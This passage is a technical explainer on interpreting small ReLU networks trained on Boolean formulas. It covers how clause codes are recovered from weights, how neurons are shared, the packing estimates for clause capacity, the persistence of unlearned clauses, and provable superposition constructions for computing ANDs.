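Sorting the columns by clause requires knowing the formula. Adler and colleagues also go in the other direction and recover the formula from the weights. For two-variable clauses, the procedure is short:

1. Replace every input weight with its absolute value.
2. Compute the correlation between every two columns. With 16 variables there are 120 pairs.
3. Match each variable with the one whose column correlates with its own most strongly.

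Taking absolute values matters because the two variables of a clause have equal signs on the positive witnesses and opposite signs on the negative ones. In the raw weights, the agreement in one half of the table cancels the disagreement in the other. An invented network with eight neurons shows the effect:

| Neuron | Output weight | x₃ | x₁₁ | x₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | positive | 1 | 1 | 0 |
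| 2 | positive | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | positive | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | positive | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | negative | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 6 | negative | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | negative | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 8 | negative | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The raw column of x₃ has a correlation of −0.14 with both the column of its partner x₁₁ and the column of x₄. After taking the absolute value of each entry, the correlation is 1 with x₁₁ and 0 with x₄.

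There are 2,027,025 ways to divide 16 variables into pairs, so recovering all eight clauses by chance is very unlikely. A correct result is therefore strong evidence that the weights contain the grouping.

This method works only if the sizes of the weights differ between neurons. If every weight were 1 or −1, all the absolute columns would be identical, and only the signs could reveal the clauses. The overlap between unrelated columns must also be small, which is harder to achieve as the number of clauses grows relative to the number of neurons.

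Reusing a variable weakens the signal too. Suppose x₃ belongs to two clauses whose codes are the same size and share no neurons, and its partners appear nowhere else. The cosine similarity between the absolute columns of x₃ and each partner then drops from 1 to about 0.71. Matching x₃ with only its most similar partner would miss one of the clauses. Clauses of four variables likewise require searching for groups of mutually similar columns rather than pairs.

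Correlations between columns of absolute weights show which variables appear in the same clause, but not how the formula combines them. The clauses x₁ ∧ x₂, x₁ ∧ ¬x₂ and x₁ ∨ x₂ can all produce the same grouping. To tell them apart, one has to examine the biases and the signs of the weights, then compare the recovered formula with the network's outputs on new assignments.

### Sharing neurons when there are enough of them

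A shortage of neurons can't explain the sharing, because this network has 16 neurons for eight clauses. Adler and colleagues conjecture that shared encodings outnumber separate ones. There are about 8 × 10¹⁰ ways to give each clause two neurons of its own. If each clause may instead use any four neurons, there are 1,820 possible codes per clause and about 10²⁶ ways to choose all eight. In roughly half of these, no two clauses share more than two neurons. Gradient descent doesn't pick solutions at random, so this rough count makes the conjecture plausible but doesn't prove it.

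One result suggests that the kind of solution training finds does not depend only on how many solutions of that kind exist. In *On the inductive bias of neural networks for learning read-once DNFs*, Bronstein, Brutzkus and Globerson (2022) trained networks on read-once DNF formulas with uniform random inputs. Many networks without a neuron-by-neuron match to the clauses would have had zero training error, but gradient methods converged to compact solutions whose neurons lined up with single clauses.

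The architecture may explain the difference from the networks of Adler and colleagues. Bronstein and colleagues used a convex network, whose output is a convex function of its inputs. A single layer of ReLUs is convex if it has no negative output weights, and such a network has no negative witnesses. When two clauses share a neuron there, nothing can subtract the resulting error, so sharing does more harm. The training data also differed, so finding out which difference matters would take an experiment with both architectures on the same data.

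A second explanation involves the random initial weights. *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, by Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues, describes *incidental polysemanticity*, which arises even when a network has plenty of neurons for all its features. By chance, one neuron may start out as the best match for two unrelated features. Training then strengthens both connections, and the neuron ends up representing both features.

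Lecomte and colleagues' toy model is an autoencoder, a network that reproduces its input, with a penalty that pushes each feature towards a single neuron. With n features and m neurons, two given features start with the same best neuron with probability 1/m, so the expected number of collisions is n(n − 1)/(2m). If the two features have the same sign on the neuron, they interfere, and training separates them. If the signs are opposite, the ReLU on the output removes the error and the collision can persist. This leaves about n²/(4m) polysemantic neurons. In trained models with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons, the number of polysemantic neurons closely followed this formula, which predicts about 64 in the smallest model and four in the largest.

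For eight clauses and 16 neurons, the same reasoning gives 1.75 collisions at the start and fewer than one at the end. That is far less sharing than Adler and colleagues found, but their network spreads each clause over several neurons, and long codes collide much more often. Two sets of six neurons drawn at random from 16 share an average of 2.25 neurons. If both sets had to come from the same eight positive witnesses, the average would be 4.5.

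Differences in the training data should also reduce sharing in the clause networks. Each autoencoder training input contains a single active feature, so two features on the same neuron are never active together, and giving them opposite signs doesn't increase the error. In clause data, several variables are True at once, so a shared neuron can cause errors during training. The autoencoder therefore supports the idea that a random start can lead to sharing, but its formula doesn't predict how much sharing to expect in a clause network.

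Experiments on another toy task also show that the starting point matters. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) compared models whose biases started out negative on average with models whose biases started around zero. In models with more neurons than the task's 512 features, the negative start led to more monosemantic solutions (ones in which more neurons represent a single feature), and these performed better than the polysemantic ones. So training from the usual kind of start can settle on a solution in which features share neurons, even when a better one without sharing is available. This fits Adler and colleagues' view that gradient descent ends up in whichever kind of solution is easiest to reach.

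Shi and colleagues review incidental polysemanticity in their survey and point out that polysemantic responses alone do not show what caused them. In a clause network, the number of clauses is known, so one can at least rule out a lack of neurons as the cause.

### A negated literal flips a sign

For a four-variable clause without negation, the typical code neuron has positive weights from all four variables, a pattern Adler and colleagues label 4P. When they trained networks on clauses with one negated variable, such as x₈ ∧ x₁₇ ∧ x₂₀ ∧ ¬x₂₈, they instead found the pattern 3P1N, with three positive weights and a negative weight from the negated variable.

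A short calculation shows why. The literal ¬x₂₈ has the value 1 − x₂₈. A neuron that detects four True literals with weights of 1 and a bias of −3 therefore becomes

ReLU(x₈ + x₁₇ + x₂₀ + (1 − x₂₈) − 3) = ReLU(x₈ + x₁₇ + x₂₀ − x₂₈ − 2)

Negating a variable flips the sign of its weight and moves the bias from −3 to −2. The neuron outputs 1 when x₈, x₁₇ and x₂₀ are True and x₂₈ is False. If x₂₈ is also True, the sum and the output are both zero. If any of the other three is False, the output is zero regardless of x₂₈.

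The same substitution turns any network for a monotone formula into one for the formula with negations, so the two tasks are equally hard to represent, but they differ in how easy they are to learn from the same inputs. When only a few of 32 variables are True, ¬x₂₈ holds on most inputs and carries little information. The informative examples are those where x₂₈ and the other three variables are all True, because a network that doesn't use x₂₈ would get them wrong. If such examples are rare, training does little to strengthen the negative weight.

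A negated literal can be identified by a negative weight that recurs at the same variable across neurons, together with positive weights from the same three partners. A single negative weight does not prove that a variable appears negated, because networks trained on monotone formulas also have negative weights. A negative weight that only cancels interference would not be expected to recur with the same partners.

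### Why an AND of ORs becomes an OR of ANDs

The CNF networks of Adler and colleagues ended up with the De Morgan form, in which hidden neurons detect failed clauses. ReLU arithmetic gives a good reason for this.

Take the formula (x₁ ∨ x₂) ∧ (x₃ ∨ x₄) and give each clause one neuron. The direct approach uses ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and ReLU(x₃ + x₄) and adds the results. The alternative uses ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(1 − x₃ − x₄), each of which outputs 1 only when both variables of its clause are False:

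| x₁ x₂ x₃ x₄ | Formula | Sum of the two ORs | Sum of the two "both False" neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 0 0 0 | False | 1 | 1 |
| 1 1 0 0 | False | 2 | 1 |
| 1 0 1 0 | True | 2 | 0 |
| 1 1 1 0 | True | 3 | 0 |

The sum of the ORs is 2 in both the second and the third row, so no output threshold can separate two True variables in one clause from one in each clause. In effect, the direct approach only counts True variables. The "both False" neurons sum to 1 or more whenever a clause fails and to 0 when none does.

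Changing the bias or the size of the weights doesn't make the direct approach work. Let f(k) be the output of a clause neuron when k of its two variables are True. The network favours one True variable in each clause over two in the same clause only if 2f(1) is larger than f(0) + f(2). But ReLU is convex, so f(0) + f(2) is always at least 2f(1). With a negative output weight, 2f(1) must instead be smaller than f(0) + f(2), and the neuron ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂) satisfies this because f(0) = 1 and f(1) = f(2) = 0.

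A network could still compute a proper OR by capping the sum at 1. This takes two neurons for each clause:

min(1, x₁ + x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

With eight clauses, the capped version would need all 16 hidden neurons. The most compact option is the equivalent De Morgan form, 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂), which needs only one neuron per clause. Multiplying the CNF out into a DNF would turn the eight two-variable clauses into 256 clauses of eight variables each.

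The network may have learned to detect failed clauses because they were rare and informative in the training data, rather than because of how ReLUs add up. Satisfied clauses are similarly rare and informative in a DNF task. Variables were True three times in four, so each clause failed on only one input in 16. An input had on average 0.5 failed clauses, 3 clauses with exactly one True variable and 4.5 with two.

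Adler and colleagues did not test the two explanations against each other. That would be hard with eight clauses and independent variables, because the labels are balanced only if each clause fails rarely, on about 8 per cent of inputs. A formula with two clauses avoids this constraint. If each variable is True with probability 0.46, the labels are almost evenly balanced, while both variables of a clause are False on 29 per cent of inputs and both True on 21 per cent. If networks trained on such data still used "both False" neurons, rarity could not be the reason. The hidden layer would have to be narrow, because a network with many spare neurons could use them to compute the capped ORs.

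### Codes behind a fixed embedding

In language models, each input number usually mixes information about many properties. The fixed matrix with which Adler and colleagues mix the variables in many of their experiments imitates this. With such an *embedding* C₀, the first hidden layer receives C₀x instead of the assignment x and computes

ReLU(W₁(C₀x) + b) = ReLU((W₁C₀)x + b)

where W₁ is the matrix of trained input weights and b the list of biases. The product W₁C₀ therefore contains the effective weight from each original variable to each neuron. Its columns have the same meaning as the columns in the earlier examples, so one can read the codes from them in the same way.

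The trained weights themselves can look quite different from the codes. Let C₀ be a 4 × 4 Hadamard matrix:

| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 2 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Input 3 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Input 4 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

A neuron for the clause x₁ ∧ x₂ needs effective weights of (1, 1, 0, 0). It gets them from trained weights of (0.5, 0, 0.5, 0), because half the first row plus half the third row is (1, 1, 0, 0). For x₃ ∧ x₄, the trained weights are (0.5, 0, −0.5, 0). The trained weights alone don't show which variables form a clause, and the minus sign in the second list doesn't indicate a negated literal.

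Adler and colleagues recovered codes in this way with Hadamard matrices and also with random embeddings. The Hadamard result is not very surprising, because a Hadamard matrix scaled so that each row has length 1 only rotates and reflects the inputs. Plain gradient descent from random normal initial weights then changes the product W₁C₀ exactly as it would change W₁ in a network without an embedding. Optimisers that adjust the step size of each weight separately, such as Adam, break this equivalence, so they don't guarantee the same outcome. A random matrix whose columns are not at right angles is a harder test, because a training step that changes one variable's effective weight also changes those of other variables.

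The method works for any known embedding matrix, as long as nothing nonlinear comes between it and the hidden layer. If the embedding has fewer dimensions than there are variables, the columns of W₁C₀ cannot vary independently, and some of the interference comes from the embedding itself.

### Two formulas in one hidden layer

Each neuron in the two-output network of Adler and colleagues has two output weights, so it can be a positive witness for the first formula and a negative witness for the second. Reading this network therefore takes an extra step, which is to split the rows separately for each output before looking for codes. Each variable's column also combines two codes, one from each formula.

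This makes the correlation method harder to use. If the two codes of every variable are equally long and unrelated codes share no neurons, the absolute columns of variables that share a clause in one formula have a similarity of only 0.5, compared with 1 in the ideal single-formula case. The absolute columns also can't show which formula a match belongs to, so one has to look at the output weights of the neurons where the two columns overlap.

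When Adler and colleagues tried more outputs, accuracy fell from 97.30 per cent with two to 95.05 per cent with three and about two thirds with four. Part of this drop is expected, because more outputs mean more chances for at least one to be wrong. If an input counts as correct only when all the outputs are right, and the outputs err independently, the error rate per output is about 1.4 per cent with two outputs, 1.7 per cent with three and 10 per cent with four.

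## Finding how many clauses a network can hold

The network with four outputs had to fit 32 clauses into 32 neurons, and it often failed. To find where such failures begin, Adler and colleagues went back to a single output and kept the 32 inputs. They combined hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 neurons with random formulas of 2 to 64 four-literal clauses. They measured the error and counted the codes in the weights to see whether the two change together.

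### Counting patterns and comparing them with chance

For any neuron and any clause, four input weights connect the neuron to the clause's variables. Adler and colleagues record only the signs of these weights. They count positive and negative witnesses separately, because the two groups need different patterns. In networks with an embedding, they use the signs of the effective weights, W₁C₀.

A raw count means little, because random weights produce every pattern too. If positive and negative signs are equally common and independent, the expected shares are:

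| Pattern | Possible arrangements of signs | Share expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 4P | 1 | 6.25% |
| 3P1N | 4 | 25% |
| 2P2N | 6 | 37.5% |
| 3N1P | 4 | 25% |
| 4N | 1 | 6.25% |

An untrained network with 32 neurons and 32 clauses has 1,024 neuron–clause pairs, and about 64 of them show 4P by chance. Half of those are on positive witnesses, where they look exactly like learned codes.

The chance level also depends heavily on how many weights are positive. The expected share of 4P is 6.25 per cent when half the weights are positive, 13 per cent when 60 per cent are, and 2.6 per cent when 40 per cent are, because all four signs must be positive. Adler and colleagues therefore compare each trained network with a random matrix that has the same balance of signs, so any excess over that baseline comes from where the positive weights are rather than how many there are.

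The balance of positive and negative weights should match within each group of witnesses as well as overall. Suppose 60 per cent of the weights are positive on the positive witnesses and 40 per cent on the negative ones. The matrix as a whole is then evenly balanced, but a baseline of 6.25 per cent would be less than half the correct baseline for 4P codes on positive witnesses.

Another weakness of counting signs is that a tiny weight counts as much as a large one. A neuron with weights of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.01 has a 4P pattern but hardly responds to the fourth variable. *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space* (Bebchuk and Shavit, 2026) therefore also measures a code's *margin*, which for 4P is the smallest of the four weights, here 0.01. For patterns with negative weights, the paper first reverses the signs of those weights.

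### Where errors begin

In the trained networks, 4P appeared on positive witnesses more often than expected by chance. As Adler and colleagues added clauses, the number of 4P codes per clause fell. Errors began at about 1.5 to 2 codes per clause, close to the point where the formula had as many clauses as the network had neurons.

In principle one code per clause should be enough, since a single neuron with four weights of 1 and a bias of −3 computes the AND exactly. But this requires zero weights on all the other variables, and a neuron shared between clauses has nonzero weights on some of them. Suppose those other weights are 1 or −1 at random. In the generated data, a near-miss has three True variables in the clause and one to three elsewhere, so the weighted sum is 3 plus or minus the contribution of these extras. If the three cases are equally common, the sum reaches 4 on about 42 per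 cent of near-misses. A satisfied clause comes with zero to two extras, which pull the sum below 4 about 25 per cent of the time. One shared neuron is therefore a poor detector, and the network needs several whose errors partly cancel, or negative witnesses that subtract the errors.

The negative witnesses mostly used 3N1P patterns (three negative weights and one positive) in small formulas, and 2P2N took over as the number of clauses grew. Both can detect a clause that almost holds. A 3N1P neuron with a large positive weight computes, for example,

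ReLU(3x₁ − x₂ − x₃ − x₄)

This neuron outputs 0 when all four variables are True and 1 when exactly one of x₂, x₃ and x₄ is False. If only x₁ is False, it still outputs 0, so another neuron with its positive weight on a different variable has to detect that case. A 2P2N neuron such as ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄) also outputs 0 for a satisfied clause, but it detects only two of the four possible near-misses, when x₃ or x₄ is the only False variable. 2P2N has two advantages when a neuron must serve many clauses. It needs no unusually large weight, and it is the most common pattern by chance, so more of the required signs are already in place. This may be why 2P2N becomes dominant, though the pattern counts alone don't show that.

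### The packing estimate

Adler and colleagues explain the onset of error with a count of how many 4P codes fit into the weight matrix. Let j be the number of neurons, ℓ the number of inputs, k the number of clauses and ρ the share of neurons that are positive witnesses. The estimate takes three steps:

1. There are jρ positive witnesses, each with ℓ input weights. If half of these weights are positive, each positive witness has ℓ/2 positive weights.
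2. A 4P code uses four positive weights, so one neuron has room for ℓ/8 codes, and all the positive witnesses together have room for jℓρ/8.
3. Dividing by the number of clauses gives jℓρ/(8k) codes per clause.

With 32 neurons, 32 inputs and 32 clauses, and half the neurons as positive witnesses, this comes to 32 × 32 × 0.5 / (8 × 32) = 2, the upper end of the range in which errors began.

*Toy Models of Combinatorial Interpretability* claims to "exactly quantify and explain" how a network's size relates to the set of features it can compute with low error. The packing estimate is too rough for that. The rest of this subsection tests it with plain arithmetic on the formula, which is not a result from the experiments. For 32 inputs and ρ = 0.5, the estimated codes per clause are:

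| Clauses | 16 neurons | 32 neurons | 64 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| 8 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| 16 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 32 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 64 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Chance level, any number of clauses | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |

In each column the estimate reaches 2 when clauses equal neurons, which matches the observed onset. But this match depends on the number of inputs. Setting the estimate to 2, with ρ = 0.5, gives

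k = jℓ/32

The number of clauses equals the number of neurons only because ℓ is 32. The formula allows one clause for every 32 input weights, because two codes need eight positive weights, half the weights are negative, and half the neurons are negative witnesses. If errors begin at 1.5 codes per clause instead of two, the limit for 32 neurons and 32 inputs rises from 32 to about 43 clauses.

With 64 inputs and 32 neurons, the formula predicts that errors begin at 64 clauses. If the number of neurons alone set the limit, errors would still begin at 32 clauses. An experiment could distinguish the two predictions with little compute. Doubling both the inputs and the clauses would keep each variable in four clauses on average, so sharing between clauses would not change. The experimenter would have to double the number of examples to keep the same number per clause, and keep the number of True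 variables at four to six.

The last two rows of the table are identical, which reveals a flaw in the estimate. A random positive witness has a 4P pattern for a given clause with probability 1/16. With j/2 positive witnesses, chance alone therefore gives j/32 codes per clause, regardless of the number of clauses. The packing estimate, jℓ/(16k), falls to the same level at k = 2ℓ, or 64 clauses for 32 inputs. For larger k, the estimate is below the chance level, so it can't be a true upper limit.

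The second step wrongly gives every code four positive weights of its own. Clauses that share variables can also share weights. For example, x₁ ∧ x₂ ∧ x₃ ∧ x₄ and x₁ ∧ x₂ ∧ x₅ ∧ x₆ need only six positive weights on one neuron, not eight. Such savings are common when 64 random clauses use 32 variables. The extra codes have a drawback, because a neuron with these six weights responds just as strongly when x₁, x₂, x₃ and x₅ are true, which satisfies neither clause.

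The estimate also does not account for whether the codes are different. In the read-once formulas of Kong and colleagues, ℓ = 4k, so the estimate becomes j/4 codes per clause for any number of clauses. By this estimate, a network with eight neurons has room for two codes per clause whether the formula has eight clauses or 800. But if four of the eight neurons are positive witnesses, they form only six different pairs. With eight clauses, at least two would have to use the same pair of positive witnesses, and then only the negative witnesses could distinguish their variables.

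Kong and colleagues trained such a network, with eight neurons and eight clauses. It reached 78.7 per cent accuracy, and clear codes appeared for only four of the eight clauses. A network that missed the other four clauses completely and made no other mistakes would get all the False examples and half of the True ones right, for an accuracy of 75 per cent. This is close to the observed accuracy, but the match could be a coincidence in a single network. Still, the result shows that an average of two available codes per clause doesn't guarantee that every clause gets one. It isn't a clean test of the role of the input count, because these inputs contained about twice as many True variables as those of Adler and colleagues, which caused more interference.

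### How codes form during training

Adler and colleagues also counted patterns during training. The 4P codes appeared early, but the error fell only after the negative witnesses' 3N1P patterns had formed.

This order makes sense for data in which every False example is a near-miss, because a 4P neuron responds to three True variables almost as strongly as to four. A network with only 4P codes has grouped the variables correctly but can't yet reject near-misses reliably. The 3N1P patterns add the evidence for False. Kong and colleagues cite this work as evidence of a tight correlation between the emergence of 4P codes and better performance, but the timing suggests that 4P codes alone improved accuracy only a little.

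Training often starts from weights that are already close to these codes. Bebchuk and Shavit followed individual *locations*, each consisting of one neuron and one clause, through training on read-once formulas. They looked for 4P on positive witnesses and 3N1P on negative ones, and counted a location as a near-code if at most one of its four weights was wrong. In their networks with 32 neurons, 39 per cent of all locations were near-codes before training. Of the locations that ended up as codes, 59 per cent had been near-codes before training.

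Starting close helped, but training still eliminated some promising locations, more often on neurons that already had near-codes for many other clauses. This looks like an effect of the packing problem. A neuron may have nearly the right signs for several clauses, but keeping all of them would cause too much interference.

The particular neurons that carry a code seem to matter less than the whole set of codes. Bebchuk and Shavit trained a network with 32 neurons, removed half of its input weights, reset the remaining ones to their initial values and trained again. The smaller network reached 76.7 per cent accuracy, against 77.1 per cent for the full one, yet only about 53 per cent of the original codes reappeared on the same neurons. Training can evidently reach almost the same accuracy through a rather different arrangement. (The experiment comes from research on *lottery tickets*, sparse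 parts of a network that can learn nearly as well as the whole when trained from their original starting weights.)

### Widening the network at 64 clauses

In another experiment, Adler and colleagues fixed the formula size at 64 clauses and varied the number of hidden neurons. Error fell as the network became wider, as it does in scaling curves for larger models.

At 64 clauses and 32 inputs, the packing estimate equals chance, so this experiment tests the estimate where it is weakest. The networks had 1.7 to 2 times as many 4P codes as the random baseline, which is well above the estimate. Training must have used the overlap between clauses by placing positive weights where they could serve several clauses at once.

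Overlap also makes each code less informative. If chance gives two codes per clause in a network with 64 neurons, 1.7 to 2 times the chance number is 3.4 to 4 codes per clause. That is above the standard of 1.5 to 2, but the codes share far more of their weights than codes for a smaller formula would, so the same number of codes per clause may not give the same error at 16 and at 64 clauses.

These networks trained for half as many epochs as those in the main sweep, which makes the curve harder to interpret. Wider networks may learn faster, so some of the error in the narrower ones may come from unfinished training rather than too little capacity.

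*Pareto Frontiers in Deep Feature Learning* (2023) gives a reason to expect this. It studies parity functions of a few relevant variables and treats width as a form of parallel search. Each additional neuron is another random start, so a wider network is more likely to contain a neuron whose starting weights let it learn the relevant variables from less data. The advantage of near-codes in Bebchuk and Shavit's experiments suggests that lucky starts matter for clauses too.

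If search is the bottleneck for narrow networks, longer training, more data or many restarts should eventually produce one with low error. If the bottleneck is packing, meaning there is no room for the codes, none of these should help much. The best result from several hundred starts on a single formula could distinguish the two explanations, but averages over ten formulas can't.

### Whether a shortage of codes causes the errors

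Adler and colleagues conclude that the network computes clauses with codes and has no other method, so it starts to make mistakes when it has too few codes. The sweep fits this explanation, but it establishes only that the shortage of codes and the mistakes begin at about the same formula size.

Adding clauses also leaves fewer True examples for each one. Half of the 20,000 examples for each formula are True, so a formula with two clauses has about 5,000 True examples per clause, one with 32 has about 310, and one with 64 has about 156. Each variable also appears in more clauses, which makes the target harder to learn. These factors probably contribute to the error, but they don't depend on the network's width. As the width changes, errors still begin near the point where the number of clauses equals the number of neurons, so the network's size must also matter. It could matter because it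 affects whether training finds a solution, rather than because it limits how many clauses the network can represent.

The claim that there is no fallback is also too strong, because Adler and colleagues observe in the same study that 3P1N patterns stand in when 4P codes run short. A group of four such neurons can separate a satisfied clause from a near-miss if each has its negative weight on a different variable of the clause. With all weights at 1 or −1 and a bias of −1, each neuron outputs 1 when the clause holds, for a total of 4. On a near-miss, one neuron outputs 2 and the others 0, for a total of 2. But the group needs four neurons to do what one 4P neuron can do, and raising the threshold to suppress interference soon breaks it. With a bias of −2, the near-miss gives a total of 1 and the satisfied clause gives 0.

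More codes don't always bring a matching gain in accuracy. Bebchuk and Shavit compared networks with the same number of non-zero input weights, counting 4P codes on positive witnesses together with 3N1P codes on negative ones. With randomly chosen connections, going from 16 to 32 neurons raised the number of codes from 46 to 98 but accuracy only from 70.7 to 73.6 per cent. Using a trained network to help choose the connections added nine more codes and another three percentage points of accuracy. Doubling the number of neurons also doubles the number of patterns that arise by chance, so much of the increase from 46 to 98 codes may have had little to do with learning.

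A network can fail to detect a clause even when the clause's code is nearly intact. In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026) trained networks on DNF formulas, then tried to make them forget one clause. One of their methods, gradient ascent, reverses training by increasing the loss on examples of that clause. They tuned it until a test network recognised none of the inputs that satisfied only the target clause, while still recognising the others. Across their experiments, the clause's weights barely changed direction. The average cosine distance from the original weights was 0.000 for positive witnesses and 0.002 for negative ones, where 0 means the same direction and 1 means a right angle.

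Cosine distance does not depend on the size of the weights, which helps explain how this is possible. If a neuron with a bias of −3 has four weights of 1, it outputs 1 when the clause holds. If all four weights shrink to 0.75, their sum is 3 and the output is 0. The pattern is still 4P and the cosine distance is zero, but the neuron no longer detects the clause. Kodama and colleagues' networks also recovered quickly when trained further on examples of the forgotten clause, recognising at least 80 per cent of its inputs again after a median of seven epochs. Training only on other clauses restored the forgotten one within 60 epochs in 46 per cent of cases, because it tended to move the weights back towards their values before gradient ascent.

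The number of sign patterns therefore measures how much clause structure the weights contain, but not how much of it the network uses. Shi and colleagues similarly say that before counting how many features that causally affect the output a network can hold, one would have to define which features are distinct, what changes to the network are allowed, how large an effect must be to count, and which behaviour should stay the same.

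To test this in a clause network, one could flip the sign of one weight in every 4P code of a single clause, then measure the error on that clause and on all the others. As a control, one could flip the signs of equally large weights that are on the same neurons but not in any 4P code. If the network depends on the codes, flipping the code weights should harm mainly the chosen clause and do more damage than the control. Repeating the test with 8, 16 and 32 clauses would show whether losing one code matters more when a clause has only one or two left.

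## Comparing trained networks with provable constructions

The DNF sweep shows where trained networks start to fail, but not whether better weights exist. To find out, one can either design a network by hand and prove that it works, or prove that no network of a given size can work. Most results of both kinds concern a task with a separate output for every AND, rather than the single output of a DNF formula.

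Let m be the number of input features, n the number of hidden neurons and s the largest number of inputs that can be True at once.

### Computing every pair with shared neurons

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) defines the *Universal-AND* task (U-AND), in which a network must compute the AND of every pair of input features in one layer. The obvious solution gives each pair its own neuron, which requires 4,950 neurons for 100 features and about 5 × 10¹¹ for a million.

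Each output is a linear readout, a weighted sum of the hidden neurons. For an AND to count as computed, its readout must stay within ε of the correct value, 0 or 1, on every permitted input. If ε is below ½, comparing the readout with ½ gives the exact answer. It isn't enough for the readout to be higher when the AND is true than when it is false, because the two values could be arbitrarily close. Hänni and colleagues show that sometimes no further layer can compute the AND of two features that meet only this weaker condition.

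Their construction shares neurons at random:

1. Connect each neuron to each input with a small probability p. A connection has weight 1.
2. Give every neuron a bias of −1, so that it responds when at least two of its inputs are True.
3. To read the AND of two inputs, average the neurons that connect to both.

With 100 inputs, 1,000 neurons and p = 0.1, two given inputs share ten neurons on average, and three share one. If only x₁ and x₂ are True, every neuron they share outputs 1, so the readout for x₁ ∧ x₂ is exactly 1. If only x₁ and x₃ are True, about one in ten of the neurons shared by x₁ and x₂ also connect to x₃ and output 1, so the readout is about 0.1 when it should be 0.

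An average error of 0.1 is harmless, but some pairs do worse than average, and there is about a one in five chance that at least one of the 4,950 pairs has no shared neuron. So p must be large enough to give every pair plenty of shared neurons, but small enough to limit interference. Hänni and colleagues set p = log²m/√n. Each pair then shares about log⁴m neurons and the error is at most about log⁴m/√n, so a width of about log⁸m/ε² keeps the error to about ε. This width grows more slowly than any positive power of m, while the number of pairs grows like m².

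### Why the inputs must be sparse

Every additional True input raises the readouts of pairs that it doesn't belong to. In the example with p = 0.1, suppose x₁ is True, x₂ is False, and s inputs are True. The readout for x₁ ∧ x₂ is then 0.1(s − 1) on average. It reaches ½ when s = 6 and 1 when s = 11, and 1 is the value for a satisfied pair on its own.

A higher threshold helps because these errors can only raise the readout. With three True inputs and ten shared neurons, a half-satisfied pair passes a threshold of ½ about 4 per cent of the time, but passes a threshold just below 1 only about seven times in a million. However, no fixed threshold works for every number of True inputs, and the random variation between pairs also grows with that number.

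A different design would probably still need sparsity. In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) point out that a single layer that computed such ANDs on all inputs with even slightly fewer neurons than ANDs would refute the Orthogonal Vectors Conjecture. According to this conjecture, no algorithm can search a large collection of vectors for two at right angles much faster than by comparing every pair.

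### Error correction in deep circuits

So far the inputs have been exactly 0 or 1. In a deeper layer the features arrive in superposition, so every reading contains some interference. Each neuron in the construction adds up about pm readings. If their errors are random and about 1/√n in size, the errors add up to about √(pm/n). With p close to 1/√n, this total is small only if n is larger than about m^(2/3).

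This rough estimate agrees with the abstract of Hänni and colleagues' paper, which gives a width of about m^(2/3) for U-AND with superposed inputs. Their theorem for this case gives a smaller width, about √m, with a suitably chosen encoding. For a million features, these widths are 10,000 and 1,000 neurons, ignoring logarithmic factors.

Stacking such layers creates a new problem, because each layer's errors become part of the next layer's input. If every layer doubled the error, an error of 0.01 would pass ½ after six layers. Hänni and colleagues therefore insert a correction layer after each AND layer. The following function illustrates the principle:

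ReLU(2z − 0.5) − ReLU(2z − 1.5)

The correction function turns every reading below 0.25 into 0 and every reading above 0.75 into 1. Applying it directly would take two neurons per feature, which would defeat the purpose of superposition, so the correction layer has to clean up the features while they remain in superposition. Hänni and colleagues state that one layer can do this for up to about n^1.5 features, which gives the exponent 2/3 in the deep case. A network of width about m^(2/3)s² and depth 2L can then reproduce a Boolean circuit of width m and depth L on all but a negligible share of sparse inputs.

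### How many neurons any network needs

Adler and Shavit study a more flexible task, in which the network must output the ANDs of k chosen pairs in a given order. The architecture is the same for every ordered list of pairs, so only the parameters can determine which list the network computes.

Their lower bound comes from counting. Parameters that occupy B bits have at most 2ᴮ different settings, so the architecture can compute at most 2ᴮ different functions. There are m(m − 1)/2 pairs to choose from, and the number of ordered lists is

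C(m(m − 1)/2, k) × k!

where C(a, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from a. B must be at least the base-2 logarithm of this number.

With 1,000 inputs, there are 499,500 possible pairs and about 2^189,000 ordered lists of 10,000 ANDs, so the parameters need at least 189,000 bits. At 8 bits per weight, this is about 23,600 weights. A network with a single n × n weight matrix needs at least 154 neurons to hold that many weights, and one with four such matrices needs at least 77 neurons per layer. Using one neuron per AND would take 10,000 neurons.

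Computing k ANDs generally requires on the order of k log k bits of parameters. If the number of layers and the number of bits per weight are constant, the width must be at least on the order of √(k log k). Equivalently, n neurons can compute at most about n²/log n ANDs. A layer that only stores features can hold a number of them that grows exponentially with n.

The bound still holds if the network makes mistakes on some inputs. Adler and Shavit pick out a large set of lists in which any two disagree on more than twice the permitted share of inputs, so one parameter setting can't be accurate enough for two different lists. Shi and colleagues specify that the permitted errors are a share of the inputs that satisfy a requested AND. This matters because, in the example with 1,000 inputs, only 2 per cent of all inputs with two True features satisfy one, and a network that always outputs 0 would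 be right on the other 98 per cent.

Adler and Shavit also give a construction that nearly reaches the lower bound. It uses about √k log k neurons, k log²k parameters and a constant number of layers, and it works as follows in the simplest case, where each input appears in at most one AND:

1. Recover an approximate value for every input from its superposed code.
2. Assign a random set of neurons to each requested AND, and send both of its inputs to that set.
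3. Apply a bias of −1 and a ReLU, so that the set responds strongly only if both inputs are True.
4. Average over each set, encode the results in superposition again and remove the remaining noise with thresholds.

The decoding and encoding matrices are large during construction, but multiplying them together in advance leaves only n × n matrices in the finished network. Inputs that appear in many ANDs need a different method because their sets would overlap too much.

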